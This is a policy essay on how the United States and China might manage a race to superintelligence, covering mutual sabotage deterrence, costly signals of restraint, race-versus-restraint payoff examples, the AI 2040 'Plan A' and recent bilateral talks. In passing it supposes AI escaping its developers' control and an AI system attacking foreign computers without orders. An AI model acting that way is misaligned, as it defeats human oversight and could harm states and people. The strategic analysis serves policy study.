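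Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of retaliating. For decades, China had at most a few hundred warheads while the United States had thousands. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so a country that accepted second place would not know how far behind it could safely fall.

Nuclear weapons make second place in AI less dangerous for China, provided that a rival with better AI cannot disarm it. The Soviet Union in 1946 had only its army to deter an attack. The gap in AI is also smaller than the nuclear gap was then, so an agreement would preserve less inequality. But if AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, China would have to decide whether to accept limits before anyone knew how well its deterrent would work.

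### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to prevent dominance that does not require either side to disarm first. They argue that a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

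To reduce the danger of war, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. This would leave two rival countries exposed to each other from the start. Neither would have to trust the other to disarm later, but each would have to rely on its own ability to detect a bid for dominance.

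That may be difficult. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argued the same year that the proposal needed changes before it could work as a deterrent. Governments would have to know which activities would provoke an attack. If the trigger is rapidly self-improving AI, outsiders may notice it too late or mistake ordinary research for it.

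False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 per cent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance. If spies identify 90 per cent of these, but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects, only about a third of their alarms will be right. A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit mostly harmless projects.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere. If each attack sets the project back two months and the attacker needs four months to prepare the next one, the project still advances at half speed. Bombing would do more damage to the buildings and chips but would be an open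 act of war.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined the risk of such attacks in a 2025 working paper. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival whose AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

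Deterrence by sabotage therefore works best once the danger is obvious, by which time it may be too late. Before then, governments may hesitate to attack or attack by mistake. The threat of sabotage could still slow a race, especially if it discouraged companies from building data centres that a rival could easily reach.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest begin with a harder case, in which the United States is certain to obtain overwhelming AI capabilities before its rivals. They ask how it could persuade those rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Truman tried to offer similar reassurance in October 1945 when he called American possession of the atomic bomb a "sacred trust". He could have said this just as easily whatever he intended, so it gave Stalin little reason to believe him.

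Patell and Guest name two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that today's penalties may matter little to a country that has become much stronger, and the type-shift problem is that a restrained government may change its mind or lose office.

States often try to show their intentions through costly signals, which work only if a state with bad intentions would be less willing to send them. Suppose the United States would lose 5 units of value in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 5 now to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 105 because it would also gain dominance. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two apart by what they give up. Regular sacrifices in later years have the same flaw if the United States must make them whatever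 it does.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, because an aggressive government would keep its word if the penalty exceeded 100. The penalty could be damage to its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy. They also suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But the chips might be worth too little to deter the United States, or it might seize them as part of the attack.

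Domestic laws could make a sudden change of policy harder. Congress might demand a say before any first strike, for example, but it would have to write the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by American forces that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that an attack using AI might involve no soldiers and end sooner.

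Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the attack impossible or extremely difficult. The United States might build AI that could not design the necessary weapons, or that refused to do so even when the government asked. Developers do not know how to make such refusals reliable, and rivals could not easily check them. A useful scientific AI might also invent something that people could turn into a weapon without its help. Finally, the guarantee would have to survive when one AI helped build the next. This could require AI whose goals nobody could change, which would be dangerous if those goals were wrong.

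Weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack would be another guarantee, if both sides could agree on how the weapons would detect one. Alternatively, an American attack might automatically shut down American data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. When Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. So even an automatic penalty can depend on other governments enforcing it.

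These measures are more promising when a rival is unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Together these give a 10 per cent chance of destruction. If the rival would start a preventive war only when that chance exceeded 8 per cent, lowering the 40 per cent to 30 would prevent the war, because the chance of destruction would fall to 7.5 per cent. Promises could therefore help to prevent a war even if nobody fully believed them.

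Under a strategy of restraint, rivals are still exposed to the United States after it gains its advantage, and they can't find out until then whether it will keep its word. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm them, because they could take the rules as a sign that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. Restraint is therefore better suited to calming rivals who are uncertain than one that thinks it is about to lose its independence.

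### Is a race self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They wrote that a race makes sense if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and act rationally. But a rival that understood this would have reason to attack before it lost. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power might also be strong enough to escape its developers' control. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI against their own country's democracy.

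Suppose two states each value sole control of superintelligence at 10, joint restraint at 5, and war, defeat or loss of control at 0. If racing carries a 40 per cent chance of losing control, racing while the other side holds back is worth 6, so it still looks better than joint restraint. If racing also carries a 20 per cent chance of provoking a war, its value falls to 4.8, and both states prefer joint restraint.

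But each must still trust the other to hold back. If both race with equal chances of winning, racing is worth 2.4 to each, while a state that holds back alone gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent confident that its rival will too. If the chance of losing control rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the confidence required falls to about 32 per cent. Evidence that superintelligence would be hard to control could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection.

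The weakest premise is that all the governments understand what is at stake. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. If China saw an American project as ordinary commercial competition, it would not attack, and in the example racing would again be worth 6. The danger of losing control would remain, but it does not follow from the military premise alone, because a narrower AI might give its owner a decisive advantage without being able to escape.

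Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that governments are so well informed. They give three reasons for the United States not to race: it might lose, it might provoke a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons and make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. It could also make developers spend less time on safety, so the least careful project might finish first.

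Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, then use part of it to make AI safe and negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not start a preventive war and that the United States would prioritize safety. The lead is also short. A country seven months ahead could pause to work on safety for at most seven months before its rival caught up.

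The political scientist Sarah Kreps objects to slowing down for a different reason. In the collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that much of the danger comes from the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so reaching it faster might make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument is more persuasive about miscalculation between states than about accidents, because faster development leaves less time to find faults.

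Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. If they are right, the United States has an opportunity it probably did not have in 1946, when Stalin's crash programme was already under way. But Stalin kept the details of his programme secret, and China could do the same. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on AI safety, which would help even if China were racing, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because methods for making AI obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

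### Developing superintelligence together

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, proposes a detailed alternative called Plan A, mainly as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before AI would have taken over AI research completely. They delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up.

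The Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the stages. In 2029 the United States and China stop developing new models but continue to use existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium to manage AI. Its members then let AI improve only to the level of the best human experts, and keep it there until about 2039 while researchers learn to make it trustworthy. After that they relax the limits. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, said in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that the purpose is to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

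Plan A reverses the order of the Baruch Plan. The United States, as the leader, would give up most of its advantage early by publishing its research. This should make the plan more attractive to China than Baruch's was to Stalin, but harder to sell to Americans. The United States might still keep an advantage in chips, which it could not share by publishing.

The plan would enforce the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side places data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia treats the host countries as convenient pieces of land, and that someone might be tempted to seize the vulnerable data centres, or to destroy them in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons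 can survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be deliberately easy to destroy. But a country that lost its data centres would still have its cities and nuclear weapons, so a mistake would be much less terrible than a nuclear war.

A long delay also gives cheats more time. If a country hid 1 per cent of its chips, training that would take one month on all of them would take 100 months, or a little over eight years, on the hidden ones. That is too slow to win a race, but fast enough to finish between 2029 and 2040. The country could also use public research to run its hidden chips more efficiently. Inspectors would therefore have to find even fairly small hidden projects.

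Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan includes a great deal about making data centres visible and vulnerable but almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. They would have to decide when to let AI improve and when it was safe enough to remove the limits. Baruch left a similar gap by not saying who would judge whether international control was working. If either country could block the next step, it might prolong the delay to suit itself, but if a majority could overrule a country's objection, China might object as the Soviet Union did.

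The table compares the main proposals by the risks they ask states to take.

| Approach | Who is exposed? | When? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's race for a healthy lead | China | Once the American lead is large enough | The United States |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Both countries | Throughout the competition | Each other |
| Restraint | America's rivals | After the United States gains an advantage | The United States |
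| Miotti's ban | Countries that obey it | For as long as it lasts | Anyone with a secret project |
| Plan A | The United States first, then both | From 2029 | Each other, the host countries and secret projects |

The first approach would also expose everyone to the risk of an AI escaping control, and the others would reduce that risk only if they slowed development or made it safer. Plan A would divide the risks most evenly between the two countries, but it would require far more cooperation than they have shown so far.

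### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and have endorsed one principle for its use with nuclear weapons. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that the most capable AI could do catastrophic harm, and their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two leaders did not set up any way to verify compliance.

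In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November. The announcements created ways to communicate, but they did not provide for inspections or limit what either country may build.

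Such steps resemble Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risks through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think these may suit AI better than formal arms control for now, because governments are still working out how they want to use it. They are also easier to accept, since neither side has to give up a capability or wait for the other to do so. An incident channel could help if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders and the victim suspected the system's government of ordering the attack.

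Many Americans would be wary of going further. NIPP (2026), a national security think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding enforcement, and that rules on AI would probably hold back the United States more than China. In 1946 mainly the Soviet Union feared unequal terms, but now the leading country fears them too. China's record on trade agreements is only indirect evidence of how it would treat limits on a technology that might threaten its survival. But the fear strengthens the case for better verification, which the two countries could start developing together before they agree on any limits.
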